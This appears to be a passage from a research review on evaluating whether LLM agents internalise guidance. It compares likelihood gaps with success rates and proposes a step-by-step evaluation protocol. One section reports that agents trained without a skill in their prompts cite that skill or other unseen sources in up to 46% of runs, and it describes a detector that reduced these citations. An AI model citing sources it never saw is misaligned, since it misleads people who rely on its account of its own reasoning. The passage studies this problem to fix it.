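Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the unguided agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 if all earlier steps were right. It completes the task with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If guidance raises the probability per step to 0.99, the agent completes the task 74% of the time. The likelihood gap is only 0.04 nats per step, or 0.002 nats per token if each step has 20 tokens.

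The total gap over 30 steps, 1.24 nats, reflects the whole difference between 21% and 74%. But the scored response contains no wrong steps, so the gap does not reflect what the agent does after one. Two agents with the same NLL on that response can therefore succeed at different rates. One might notice and correct its mistake four times in five, so that each step ends well with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99 and the agent succeeds about 74% of the time. The other might repeat the failed command until time runs out, and succeed 21% of the time.

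Ye, Lu and colleagues observed such loops in students that imitated complete runs by the stronger model. These students repeated an identical command at least five times in 13.0% of spreadsheet tests and 20.8% of app tests, compared with 0.0% and 1.2% for students trained on corrected versions of their own runs. This is probably because the stronger model rarely made the mistakes that the students later had to recover from.

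Researchers found a similar problem in model editing, which changes individual facts stored in a model's weights. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares tests that use teacher forcing with tests that use free generation, in which the model continues from its own tokens. Every editing method did worse under free generation, and the weaker methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore makes free generation a core part of its evaluation. But free generation is harder to grade. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that exact matching can reject a correct answer that uses a synonym or a different format. Games such as ALFWorld largely avoid this because they check whether the agent completed the task.

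How a likelihood gain affects behavior also depends on how the model picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. With two options, if training raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51, its log-probability rises by only 0.04 nats, but the model now chooses correctly every time. If training raises it from 0.01 to 0.40, the increase is 3.69 nats, but the model still chooses wrongly every time. With ordinary sampling, the second change would affect the model's choices far more than the first.

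#### When likelihood predicts behaviour

Likelihood comparisons can still predict whether guidance will help. *SkillScaffold* scores a skill by how much it raises the average per-token log-probability of the agent's successful unguided runs and lowers that of its failed ones. On one set of tasks, the agent succeeded 61.8% of the time without skills, 60.1% with a random skill and 63.0% with the highest-scoring skill. The success rate was 67.6% when the agent used the highest-scoring skill only if its score was positive. This is evidence that likelihood can identify guidance that helps the current model, but it doesn't show that a change in the gap measures absorption equally well.

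#### What success rates miss

Success rates can also miss faults in what the model learned. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, agents trained with the skill removed from their prompts had success rates 3.8 to 8.0 percentage points higher than agents trained with it, when both were tested without it. But the agents trained with the skill removed cited it, or another source they could not see, in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, compared with at most 2.2% for the other agents.

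The likelihood gap alone does not identify these citations either. A skill raises the probability of both "I should check the container" and a version that begins "According to the skill". The researchers therefore trained a detector on the likelihood gap and the model's hidden states. Excluding the sentences it flagged from the training loss reduced unsupported citations by 72.5% to 94.6% while preserving task success.

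### Cost, timing and access

Scoring responses takes much less time than having the model act, because a model can score all the tokens of a response in parallel but has to write a new response one token at a time and wait for the environment after each command. Shi and colleagues needed only 48 scorings per checkpoint, two for each of their 24 responses. An evaluator would need about 770 independent attempts per condition to estimate a success gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, if success rates are near 50%. The estimate from scoring may still be imprecise, though, especially when the responses come from only two games.

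*SkillScaffold* compares how much work the two methods take. Running a task K times with each of M skills and K times without a skill takes (M + 1)K attempts, or 40 when M is four and K is eight. Even with eight attempts per condition, two independent estimates of the same skill's effect had opposite signs 16% of the time. The likelihood method scores four existing runs under five prompts, which takes 20 scorings and no new attempts.

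Likelihood also responds earlier in training. If unguided success rises from 0.1% to 1%, there is still a 37% chance that 100 attempts will include no successes, but the unguided NLL of successful responses may already have fallen clearly. However, early falls are the hardest to interpret, because the model may only be learning the command format.

Token probabilities are often unavailable for closed models, but an outsider can still run one with and without guidance and check what it does.

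| Measure | What it requires | Early in training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | Token probabilities for supplied text | Sensitive, including to format | What happens after a wrong step |
| Success gap | Attempts under both prompts | Near zero if both rates are low | Whether the model succeeds or fails both ways |
| Unguided success | Unguided attempts | Often near zero | Where the ability came from |
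| *SkillScaffold* recovery | Attempts at two checkpoints | Needs a later checkpoint | Learning that did not need guidance |
| *Harness-Zero* recovery | Attempts and a detector for each behaviour | Can show partial progress | Whether the behaviour helps |
| Choi, Jo and colleagues' score | Original and trained models | Unstable if the prompt helps little | Harm, and gains from other sources |

### A combined protocol

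An evaluator can use likelihood to follow training closely and save the more expensive tests for a few checkpoints.

1. **Choose the tasks before training.** Set aside tasks that the agent will not train on, and check that the guidance helps either this model or another one on them. Then run the original model again with and without the guidance, so that the baseline does not come from the attempts used for selection.
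2. **Define the behaviours.** Write detectors for several actions that the guidance recommends, and test them on the original model's runs.
3. **Score every checkpoint.** Freeze a set of guided responses and record both NLLs as well as the gap. If token probabilities are unavailable, rely on the behavioural tests.
4. **Let the model act at a few checkpoints.** Run it with and without the guidance, using the decoding settings intended for deployment. Record both success rates, the recommended behaviours and any references to missing guidance. The guided runs will also reveal whether restoring the guidance now does harm.
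5. **Investigate disagreements.** If unguided NLL has fallen but unguided success has not risen, replay the opening of a successful guided run and let the agent finish without the guidance. With a success probability of 0.95 per step, an agent should complete a 30-step task 21% of the time from the start, 36% after a 10-step opening and 60% after 20 steps. A pattern like this suggests that small errors are accumulating. If the agent keeps failing at one step even when everything before it was right, it probably hasn't learned that step.
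6. **Repeat the tests on control runs.** Use agents trained without the guidance, with several random seeds for each kind of training.
7. **Compare likelihood and behaviour.** The case for absorption is strongest if the guided training lowers unguided NLL and increases the recommended behaviours more than the control training does. If only success improves, the agent may have found another method. If only NLL improves, the evaluator should report that the guided responses became more probable, not that the agent learned to act on the guidance.
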